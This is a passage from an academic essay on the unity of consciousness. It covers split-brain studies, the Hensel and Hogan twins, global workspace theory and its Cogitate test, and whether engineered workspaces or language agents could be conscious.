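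Epilepsy or years of adaptation may have changed a patient's brain, but an animal experiment avoids this problem. *A causal role for the posterior corpus callosum in bimanual coordination* describes temporarily blocking the rear fibres of the corpus callosum with a local anaesthetic. The animals then made fewer errors when their hands reached for separate targets, which agrees with J.W.'s drawings. But their hands also became less synchronised when reaching for the same target, so the corpus callosum may contribute to timing after all.

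Together these results count against one form of the repertoire claim. People usually can't draw two unrelated shapes well at the same time, one with each hand. This limit came from connections in the brain rather than the number of hands, because cutting those connections let J.W. use his two hands more independently. It also took away some of the coordination that most tasks need, as Bill Jenkins found with the blocks.

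### What the hemispheres still share

Gazzaniga concludes from another experiment he reviews that J.W.'s two hemispheres shared a single focus of attention. A digit appeared in one of two boxes, and an arrow on each side hinted at which one. J.W. responded faster when both arrows pointed to the correct box. When they pointed in opposite directions, he was about as slow as when there was no hint. If each hemisphere could direct attention separately, opposite arrows should have helped as well, because one hemisphere would always have been ready for the correct box.

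The hemispheres also seem to draw on a common supply of mental effort. While one hemisphere was learning ten words, the other received a list of two, ten or twenty. The patient later recognised more of the first hemisphere's words if the other list had been short. The effect was significant for J.W. but not for a second patient, V.P., when tested on her own. This partly supports the allocation claim, since the hemispheres still shared a limited resource after surgeons had cut the main connection between them. But the result doesn't show that a selector allocates the resource, since two people drawing water from one tank also each get less when the other takes more.

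This is hard to reconcile with J.W.'s success on the grids, where adding a second pattern did not worsen his performance. Gazzaniga suggests that the common limit matters mainly when a task is demanding, especially for memory. He may be right, but he proposed this explanation after seeing both results. Another experiment from 1994 found that split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when its contents were divided between left and right, which suggests that the hemispheres can scan separately even if they can't prepare for two places at once.

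The psychological refractory period can also persist after the operation. In *Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients*, Pashler and colleagues (1994) flashed one light on each side and asked four patients to respond to each light with the hand on the same side. Each task should have stayed within one hemisphere, yet all four patients showed nearly the normal delay. Pashler and colleagues inferred that structures below the cortex must force the two choices to happen one after the other. Ivry and colleagues (1998) also found the delay, but without some of the interference that other people show when the two responses are incompatible.

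Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry (2008), in *Parallel Response Selection after Callosotomy*, later presented both signals at once and gave neither task priority. People with an intact corpus callosum were much slower at the double task, while the patients were hardly slower. So the earlier delays may have come from the instruction to respond to one signal first, as Meyer and Kieras argued about the delay in general. But even a patient who deliberately holds back the second response has to detect when the first has begun. With one task in each hemisphere, that information has to cross between them, through the deeper structures or through the body.

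### Cues that pass through the body

A patient who has to name a word that only the right hemisphere received may trace its letters with a left finger on the back of the right hand, where the left hemisphere can register them. Researchers call this cross-cueing, and it can be much harder to detect than in this example. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, L.B., who could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out".

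Such cues are central to a dispute that began with *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017). Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and confirmed that neither could compare pictures across the midline. But both could report where things were, and often what they were, anywhere in view. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even when they were confident of their answers. One patient matched pictures better on the left and named them better on the right, whichever way he responded. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

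Volz and colleagues reply that this unity of response has other explanations:

- One hemisphere could cue the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face.
- Deep structures could carry rough information about location.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.

They illustrate the last point with J.W., who received the words "hot" and "dog" in different hemispheres. His left hand drew both ideas, a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never the sausage in a bun that someone who had combined the words would think of.

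Pinto and colleagues objected that cueing should take time, yet the patient's hands were no slower when the picture was on the opposite side. Volz and colleagues answer that patients have had years to become quick at cueing. This is possible, but an invisible cue that takes no time would be compatible with almost any result. Volz and colleagues propose recording the muscles of the eyes and face during the task, which would make the explanation easier to test.

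### A centimetre of spared fibres

Most of these results come from people who had surgery decades ago. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested four new patients in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025). Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, and all but about a centimetre at the back in the fourth, B.T. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other.

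| Patient | Cut | Months since surgery | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B.T. | all but about 1 cm | 70 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| T.J. | complete | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| L.J. | complete | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| N.R. | complete | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

T.J. also insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although that hand could locate every touch. When her right hand failed to copy a block pattern, she said something was wrong with her eyes. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

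B.T. showed no sign of a divided brain in any test. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass only the visual ones, because the fibres he still has normally connect visual areas. Santander and colleagues studied brain imaging of the same group. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports their finding that activity in his two hemispheres was still coordinated across many networks, unlike in the patients with complete cuts.

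B.T. also had the longest time to recover, about six years compared with six months to three years for the others. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since V.P.'s hands could still draw independently about 17 years after her operation. But over time, B.T.'s brain may have started using its remaining fibres in new ways. Other patients with a similar remnant had some difficulties when researchers tested them within months of surgery.

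The three complete cases led Bekir and colleagues to doubt that control stays unified after a full cut. Their results challenge Pinto and colleagues, particularly for touch, but the study wasn't a direct replication. Its visual test required patients to count fingers or compare numbers, not to report whether or where something had appeared, the tasks split-brain patients do best. In a news release from the university, *New findings in split-brain science*, Fernandez (2025) went further and wrote that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The tests measured whether information reached the other hemisphere. It clearly did in B.T., but that doesn't establish whether he has one consciousness while T.J. has two.

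All this evidence rests on very few people. Gazzaniga notes that in most patients the right hemisphere showed little ability to do the tasks at all, so researchers studied the exceptions repeatedly. J.W. took part in the experiments with grids, arrows, word lists and drawing, and he was the only patient in the grid and arrow experiments. Severe epilepsy may have rearranged these brains long before surgery, and full callosotomy has become rare, so few new patients will be available to check the findings. J.W.'s case is enough to refute the claim that nobody with two hands can draw two shapes without interference, but it can't establish what usually happens when an operation divides a brain.

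### One consciousness or two

Volz and colleagues think that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. It can match a picture to a related word, remember it and start a suitable action without the patient being able to say anything about it. They find it hard to believe that so much could happen unconsciously. Schechter objects to the opposite view on the grounds that if experiences belong together because of how they interact, then experiences in hemispheres that barely interact don't belong together.

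Those who think a split-brain patient has a single consciousness can point to people with intact brains. When someone tracks several moving objects, each hemisphere independently follows those on the opposite side, yet the person seems to experience all the objects together. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this view by comparing a split-brain patient to someone watching a film with the sound out of sync, who experiences both sound and picture but can't combine them. The comparison explains why patients fail to match pictures across the midline, but it doesn't explain as well why the patient who drew a dollar sign sincerely denies having drawn it.

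Tim Bayne has defended a third possibility, that one stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres. This would explain why patients who see a face made of two different halves often respond to only one half. But J.W. remembered two sequences at once and drew two figures at once. If the switching view is right, either he was unconscious of one sequence and one figure, or the switches were too quick to notice.

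Schechter holds that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Each hemisphere supports its own perceptions, thoughts and intentions, and affects the other mainly from outside, through what the body does, so there are two thinkers. But being a person also involves the ability to recognise oneself as distinct from others and deal with them on that basis. The two thinkers can't do this with each other, because neither treats the other as somebody else and each uses "I" for the whole human being. In her view, they therefore take part in social life as one person.

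This explains why people who know a patient well meet only one person, which is puzzling on the plain two-streams view. It does so by separating the question of how many thinkers there are from the question of how many persons there are, which other views treat as one. A critic can therefore accept the evidence for two thinkers and still ask why personhood should depend on relations with others. Other philosophers have suggested that there are two subjects who share some experiences, or that "how many?" has no whole-number answer, as with Hurley's patient who saw the 6 and the 7.

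De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that might narrow the options. A patient would choose freely among four things and imagine doing an activity that represents the choice, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree on ten choices in a row about once in a million attempts ((1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001). Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence against a single chooser. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres with the same memories and tastes might make the same choices, and deep connections might pass a choice from one to the other.

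### Two people in one body

Abby and Brittany Hensel, who were born in Minnesota in 1990, have two heads, two brains and two spinal cords, but share one pair of legs. Each controls the arm and leg on her own side and feels touch mainly on that side. They learned to walk as small children, and later to swim and ride a bicycle. Both passed a driving test, and when they drive, Abby works the pedals, Brittany works the indicators, and both steer.

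No one who meets the Hensel sisters doubts that they are two people, each with her own opinions. Korsgaard argued that having only one body forces a person to act as one agent. The Hensels face almost exactly the problem she described, because neither can walk anywhere unless the other does. They solve it by cooperating, and they remain two agents and two subjects. Their case is the best counterexample in this field to inferring a single mind from coordinated behaviour. It also makes Lockwood's question about twins joined near the head less hypothetical. The sisters have exchanged signals through a shared body since birth, and nothing suggests that their experiences have merged.

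Scientists have published very little about how the sisters time their steps, but coordinating them does not require a central selector. Each twin can feel the other's movements through the trunk they share, just as two people feel each other's efforts through a crank. They can talk about larger matters, such as where to live. Schechter's condition for being two persons also fits them well, because each recognises the other as somebody else, which the thinkers she finds in a split-brain patient never do.

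Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are in nearly the opposite position. Each has her own body and limbs, but they are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. The journalist Susan Dominus visited them when they were four and described them in the *New York Times Magazine* (2011). When Krista drank quickly through a straw, Tatiana put a hand to her own chest and said "Whoa!" Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. Their neurosurgeon had covered one girl's eyes and recorded a response in her visual cortex when a light flashed in her sister's eyes, but had not published the result.

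These reports come from family life and informal tests, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If they are accurate, signals cross from one sister's senses to the other's brain, while the sisters keep separate likes, dislikes and conversations. The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that they probably share some experiences, so that both have the same single experience of tasting ketchup. Alternatively, one signal could produce two tastes, a pleasant one in Krista and an unpleasant one in Tatiana. Both accounts predict that the signal reaches both sisters, so recording both brains at once could show where it goes but not which account is right.

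## Global workspace theories of consciousness

Whether the Hogan sisters share one taste of ketchup or have one each depends partly on what has to happen to a signal before anyone experiences it. According to global workspace theory, the signal has to win a competition for a scarce resource. The psychologist Bernard Baars published the theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed how a brain could implement it.

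### From specialists to broadcast

Baars borrowed the idea from artificial intelligence programs in which specialised routines worked on a problem together by reading and writing on a shared "blackboard". As Shanahan (2010) explains in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, the theory describes a repeating cycle:

1. Many specialist processes run in parallel. One might recognise faces, another keep the body balanced and a third recall where things are.
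2. Specialists compete, alone or in coalitions, to put their information into the workspace.
3. The workspace has little capacity, so the winner shuts out its rivals.
4. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists.
5. The specialists respond to it, and a new competition begins.

On this theory, information is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. Information that stays within the specialist processes is unconscious but can still guide behaviour. Shanahan imagines a commuter crossing Victoria Station in London who steers round a newspaper kiosk, apologises to someone he brushes against, and remembers neither a minute later.

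*Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the advantages and drawbacks of this arrangement. Specialists working separately can process a great deal at once, but they can only do routine tasks in familiar situations. The workspace lets them deal with a new situation together, but this is slow and inefficient because so little information fits through it.

In Dehaene's version, the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that connect distant specialists. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes these neurons as particularly dense in the prefrontal, temporoparietal and cingulate regions of the cortex. They excite one another, so information enters the workspace suddenly, which Dehaene calls ignition.

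Feedback could turn a slight difference between two flashes of light into a large and lasting difference in activity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of workspace neurons switches on when its total input exceeds 0.6 and, once on, sends 0.5 back to itself. A flash that supplies 0.55 leaves the group silent, but one that supplies 0.65 switches it on and raises its total input to 1.15. If that flash then fades to 0.2, the total is still 0.7, so the group stays on.

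Dehaene's group found that when a pattern quickly covers a word (masking), the word can activate visual areas of the brain without the person seeing it. When people do see the word, activity also spreads to frontal and parietal areas. According to *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior*, supporters of the theory also use the workspace to explain why people are slow to do two unfamiliar tasks at once.

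### Two kinds of scarcity

The workspace has limited capacity, and a body has a limited number of hands and mouths, but these limits are independent. Paralysis can leave someone able to move only their eyes, and nothing in the theory implies that this person's workspace has shrunk. Extra arms wouldn't enlarge it either. A system can also have a single effector and no workspace, as a motorised door does.

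Competition can also occur when no effector is scarce. When an experimenter shows vertical stripes to one eye and horizontal stripes to the other, people usually see one set at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. Their limbs don't prevent them from seeing a criss-cross pattern instead. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, suggest that a workspace helps to resolve such ambiguities, and that brains came under pressure to resolve them quickly because the natural world is full of unpredictable dangers and opportunities.

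A small workspace would give people's conscious thought a kind of unity, since only one coalition can fill it at a time. But workspace theory assumes that the workspace is small rather than deriving this from the fact that people have only one body. A supporter of the allocation claim therefore needs a further argument that having one body requires a small workspace.

### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan comes closest to supplying one. He describes a cook who needs tinned tomatoes but can't find the tin-opener. She searches the playroom and tries two neighbours. Then she makes a hole in the lid with an awl and a hammer, widens it with a screwdriver, prises it open with pliers and mashes the tomatoes with the handle of a teaspoon until they fall out. She has never done any of this before. Her solution combines what she knows about her children, her neighbours and her toolbox.

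His later article, *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, connects this kind of inventiveness with the limits of the body. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal has one body, which can't move left and right at the same time.
2. So a single coalition of brain processes has to win control of behaviour.
3. In a new situation, the best coalition may be one that has never formed before.
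4. Any process must therefore be able to join with any other, and connecting them all directly would take too much wiring.
5. A small "connective core" of brain regions with very many connections can pass signals between them instead.
6. The core can carry only a little at once, so coalitions compete for it and the winner excludes the rest.
7. The whole brain has then taken part in producing one response.

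Shanahan summarizes the result as "unity from multiplicity, serial from parallel". In the book he suggests that such a response comes from "a unified subject".

There is good evidence that brains have a core of this kind. Shanahan cites a map by Hagmann and colleagues that divides the human cortex into 66 regions, which form six clusters. Twelve of the regions, along the midline, act as hubs between the clusters. Researchers have found similar cores in cats and macaques. *Graph measures in task-based fMRI* adopts Shanahan's hypothesis and notes that the brain becomes more or less integrated as task demands change. These findings show that signals from many regions can meet in the core, but not that one coalition takes it over completely.

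### Where a selector would be enough

The argument uses the body's limits in its first two steps, neither of which requires a workspace. Shanahan says a controller with a fixed set of behaviours "can function perfectly well without" a workspace. A free-range chicken, for example, feeds, lays, roosts, dustbathes and flees. Something has to stop it from feeding and fleeing at once, but a selector such as the basal ganglia could do that, or the behaviours could inhibit one another.

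Having one body also doesn't require a single winner for the whole brain. In Shanahan's fuller account of the commuter, one coalition of processes walks him across the station while another goes over a quarrel he had with his wife at breakfast. The second coalition wins the workspace, but the first, which isn't competing for it, keeps control of his legs. The article says that the winning coalition's victory "must be complete", but here the victory doesn't include control of the legs.

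A robot controller that Shanahan designed earlier explicitly separates the two jobs. A component modelled on the basal ganglia selects the action, and the workspace supplies it with better information. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan 2006), a simulated robot faces a coloured cylinder, with a harmful one out of view on its right and a rewarding one out of view on its left. Its reflexes favour turning right. The basal ganglia component picks that action but holds it back while a loop that includes the workspace rehearses the turn internally and predicts the harmful cylinder. That prediction lowers the action's priority. The robot then rehearses turning left, predicts the reward and makes the turn.

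The next three steps give the workspace its function. A selector can choose only among the candidates it receives, and the cook is stuck because no process has yet proposed using an awl. Thirty specialists can form more than a billion coalitions (2³⁰), so no component could check them one at a time. If the workspace broadcasts the problem, all the specialists can test their own relevance at once. Shanahan is right that this makes an enormous search more manageable, although the relevant specialists still have to find a combination that works.

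This version of the repertoire claim is better than the one about degrees of freedom. A system that has to invent new behaviour needs its parts to share information widely, but this need comes from the number of possible combinations rather than a shortage of limbs. The cook would still have to think of the awl if she had six hands, and a program that searches for mathematical proofs has the same difficulty without a body.

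The sixth step adds an assumption, because a channel with limited capacity doesn't have to give everything to one user. Shanahan points out that a busy telephone network shares its capacity fairly, so every caller gets a slightly worse line. He proposes that the brain's core works differently, and one of his reasons is that a limited core lets a person chain mental operations together. Someone who subtracts seven from 100 and then seven from the answer needs the first result before starting the second subtraction. The steps within a train of thought therefore have to come in order, but that isn't a reason to have only one train of thought.

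A bottleneck may also be much older than inventive thinking. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* traces the workspace back to the fish counterpart of the hippocampus. Most of the information from the outer part of a fish's forebrain that directly affects behaviour has to pass through this structure. If this account is correct, the bottleneck probably didn't evolve to help animals find new uses for tools, though it may do so now.

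### From one workspace to one subject

Unlike the argument from one body, workspace theory provides a bridging principle from what a brain does to what it experiences. It also changes how to count subjects. If the signal from the ketchup enters two workspaces, the Hogan sisters have two tastes. If the sisters share part of a workspace, Cochrane's description of a single shared taste becomes more plausible. After a complete callosotomy, each hemisphere still has its own long fibres and might be able to ignite by itself, which would suggest two streams of consciousness. Deep connections might instead keep the two halves igniting together. Researchers could look for both patterns, but the theory has no criterion for how strongly two workspaces must interact to count as one.

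The workspace also holds only a little at a time, yet a person who glances at a street seems to see the whole scene at once. Shanahan compares this impression to the light in a refrigerator, which seems always to be on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door. Any detail of the street is available as soon as the person checks for it, so all the details seem to be present already. On this view, much of the apparent unity of a rich experience consists in how easily its parts could enter the workspace.

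Shanahan's *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject* (2005) gives the body a different role that doesn't depend on competition. A broadcast is useful only if all the specialists can interpret it and all of them work towards a common end. A compact body meets both conditions, because every message concerns the world as it appears from the body's location and every specialist helps to look after that body. Shanahan concludes that a being with widely scattered sense organs couldn't be a conscious subject, although the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had allowed that it could.

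This explains why the contents of one person's workspace fit together so well, but it assumes there is a single workspace. The Hensel sisters share a body and both look after it, yet they have two brains and two points of view. The claim about scattered beings is also doubtful, because a program could combine pictures from twenty distant cameras into one map, and all its parts could use that map for one purpose without sharing a location.

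### Conflicts over skeletal muscle

In 2005 the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella tied consciousness more directly to the body, arguing that people are aware of one of the body's conflicts only when both sides need the skeletal muscles, which move the limbs and chest. Someone carrying a very hot dish feels both the urge to drop it and the wish to get dinner to the table, and an underwater swimmer feels the urge to breathe while resisting it. But people don't feel competing signals widen and narrow the pupil, or notice the brain reconciling the sight of a speaker's lips with a sound that doesn't match them.

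Morsella proposed that consciousness exists to let the brain's high-level response systems influence the skeletal muscles together. It gives the systems access to one another's demands, and their combined influence, rather than consciousness itself, determines what the muscles do. This is closer to distributed arbitration than to control by a central selector. His group later asked people to keep still while intending two movements at once, and participants reported stronger feelings when the movements were incompatible than when they were compatible.

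However, bodies settle many conflicts over skeletal muscle unconsciously. Sherrington cut off dogs' spinal cords from their brains and found that a painful stimulus to the foot could interrupt the scratching movement of the same leg. The two reflexes need opposed uses of the same muscles, and the spinal cord settled the conflict without the brain. Swallowing and breathing also share the throat, so when people swallow in their sleep, the brainstem briefly stops their breathing, and they feel no conflict.

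Morsella can answer that these are low-level reflexes and the theory concerns only higher systems, such as those for avoiding pain and for pursuing a plan. This restriction is fair if researchers can identify the higher systems without relying on whether people feel conflicts between them. Otherwise, the theory is circular. Conscious experience also occurs without any conflict, as when someone lies still and listens to music. Morsella could say that the brain keeps the contents of such experiences available in case a conflict arises. But then conflict over muscles doesn't explain when people are conscious, even if it explains why consciousness evolved.

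### Targets, actions and needs

The neuroscientist Björn Merker also starts from the body but focuses on movement. A moving animal has to decide which object to go for, what to do and which need to meet, and each choice depends on the other two. The nearest berry is the best target for a hungry animal but not for a thirsty one, and a distant pool may be a poor target if the route is exposed. Movement also shifts everything the animal sees, so its brain has to separate changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world.

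*Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (Merker, 2007) argues that the upper brainstem solves these problems together by combining targets, actions and needs in a model of the world centred on the body. Merker identifies this arrangement with a basic form of consciousness. He supports the view with observations of children born with almost no cerebral cortex, some of whom smile, laugh, cry and turn towards familiar people.

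Merker gives a good reason for a moving body to combine three kinds of information, the same reason that an animal's legs and neck need coordination. But Prescott and colleagues' foraging robot also combined all three, using a few weighted sums, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. Merker's account therefore depends on the model of the world from a central viewpoint, which that robot lacked.

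Unconscious arbitration is harder to use as evidence against Merker's theory than against Morsella's. A rat that has lost all of its brain in front of the superior colliculus can still find and eat food among its whiskers. Most workspace theorists would call this unconscious, but Merker could take it as a sign that the brainstem supports experience, and the rat's behaviour doesn't show who is right. People with blindsight provide a better test because they can report what they see. Despite damage to the visual cortex, they can often point to objects that they say they don't see, probably with help from the superior colliculus. If selecting a target in the superior colliculus were enough for experience, they should see those objects.

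Merker can reply that cortical damage also disturbs the midbrain. In the 1960s, James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to anything on the opposite side. When he damaged the superior colliculus in the other half of the brain, they began to respond again. The first operation had evidently suppressed a midbrain that could still guide the animal. This weakens the argument from blindsight, but it doesn't explain how patients can point accurately without reporting any experience.

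Colin Klein and Andrew Barron extended Merker's approach to insects, whose brains also combine information about the surroundings, the body and its needs. Shanahan (2016), in *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action*, argues that their view is compatible with the core claims of workspace theory. Both approaches require information to be combined, but workspace theory also requires it to win a competition and reach specialists throughout the brain, while for Klein and Barron a map that guides the body is enough.

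### The Cogitate experiment

Workspace theory had an unusually demanding test in a project called Cogitate, which brought together its supporters, supporters of its rival, integrated information theory, and neutral researchers. They agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole, which doesn't require a limited store or a broadcast, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

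*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants. They looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures faced left, right or forwards. In each block, participants watched for two particular targets, so only some kinds of picture were relevant to the task. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people (fMRI) and magnetic fields around the heads of 102 (MEG), and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

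According to global workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should represent what a person is conscious of. It should ignite briefly when a picture appears, hold the content silently, and ignite again when the picture disappears and the workspace updates.

| Prediction for the prefrontal cortex | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Its activity distinguishes faces from objects, whatever the task | Yes, with about 70% accuracy in the electrode data (chance is 50%) |
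| Its activity shows which way a face is pointing | Not in the electrode or fMRI data; about 35% in the MEG data (chance is 33%) |
| It ignites when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Many sites responded to the appearance, but none of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses |
| It briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects | Not on the measure chosen in advance; yes on another measure |

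The theory's clearest failure is the missing prefrontal response when the picture disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that weak measurements can't explain this, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared. An exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but earlier than the theory predicted. The absence of information about direction is also awkward for the theory, since people can see which way a face is pointing.

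Integrated information theory did better on some points. Electrode recordings from the back of the brain distinguished which way faces were turned with about 95% accuracy, and 25 of 657 electrodes there recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. But the theory predicted that areas within this region would stay synchronised throughout, and they didn't. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge central claims of both theories.

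Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. They could reply that people may not consciously register the moment when an unimportant picture disappears, in which case the workspace has nothing to update. This is reasonable, but they had agreed to the prediction beforehand. They could also reply that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment never compared seen pictures with unseen ones. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when the theories predict brain activity, not the theories' mathematical or computational core. Workspace theorists could therefore move the workspace to other brain areas and keep the rest of the theory, though each such change makes the theory harder to refute.

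The experiment provides little evidence about unity in particular. Each picture appeared alone in the centre of the screen with the participant's full attention, so no two pictures competed to enter a workspace. The experiment therefore hardly tested the narrow entrance, the part of the theory that would unify conscious thought. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the theories in non-human primates and mice.

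### Workspaces that engineers build

Engineers can build a workspace without knowing whether brains have one. Anirudh Goyal and colleagues (2021) added one to neural networks made of many specialist modules. At each step, the modules compete to write to a small number of memory slots, and every module then reads the slots. With 100 modules, comparing every module with every other takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 comparisons, while writing to and reading from eight slots takes 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600. Goyal and colleagues also found that the workspace often improved performance, and suggested that its small size encourages modules to specialise.

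Rousslan Dossa and colleagues (2024) gave a workspace to an agent that uses sight and sound to navigate realistic simulated buildings. This agent did better than one with a standard recurrent network when both had a small working memory. The result is evidence that a workspace makes good use of a small memory, but not that an agent with a body needs its memory to be small.

Whether such systems might be conscious is a separate question. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) listed 14 indicators from several scientific theories. A system with more of them is a stronger candidate for consciousness. Four of the indicators come from workspace theory: specialist modules that work in parallel; a workspace with limited capacity, which forces the system to select what enters it; broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the modules; and attention that depends on the system's current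 state, so that the system can consult modules one after another. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one.

A car's CAN bus shows why having a few of these indicators isn't enough. Its units work in parallel and compete for a wire that carries one message at a time, and every unit receives the winning message. The car therefore has, at least minimally, the first three of the four workspace indicators. It lacks the fourth because it doesn't use one message to decide which unit to consult next in a chain of reasoning.

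Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that some language agents come much closer. These programs combine a language model with separate components for perception, memory and planning. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, workspace theory requires parallel modules, a bottleneck that they compete to pass, a workspace that holds and works on the winning contents, and a broadcast back to enough of the modules. They conclude that if the theory is correct, language agents either are already conscious or could easily be made so. Anyone who thinks that consciousness needs a living body or a particular kind of physical network will reject the theory as well as the conclusion.

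### A bottleneck added by choice

In workspace theory, a language agent's bottleneck should count as a real bottleneck, even though an engineer can widen the agent's workspace by changing a setting. The theory describes what a system does with information, and a bottleneck has the same effects whether evolution or a programmer put it there.

The small workspace isn't evidence that scarcity forces unity. To show that, one would have to enlarge the workspace and find that the agent could no longer act coherently. If the larger workspace worked just as well, the small one was a design choice. If it worked worse because the modules received too much irrelevant information, selection would be useful even when memory was plentiful, but for a reason unrelated to the number of limbs.

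Enlarging the workspace also raises a problem for the theory. Suppose engineers gradually widen a conscious agent's workspace until everything its modules produce fits inside. Every module still receives all the information it did before, and more. If limited capacity is necessary for consciousness, the agent has stopped being conscious at some point, and proponents of the theory must explain why more sharing would have that effect. If broadcast alone is enough, the agent may be conscious of many unrelated things at once, and limited capacity no longer explains why conscious thought is unified.

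Several workspaces can also share a body. Two language agents could steer one robot by adding up their scores for each movement and choosing the movement with the highest total, as in Q-decomposition. The robot would never try to go left and right at once, and an observer might take it for a single agent. Under workspace theory, the robot would still contain two candidates for consciousness, one for each workspace.
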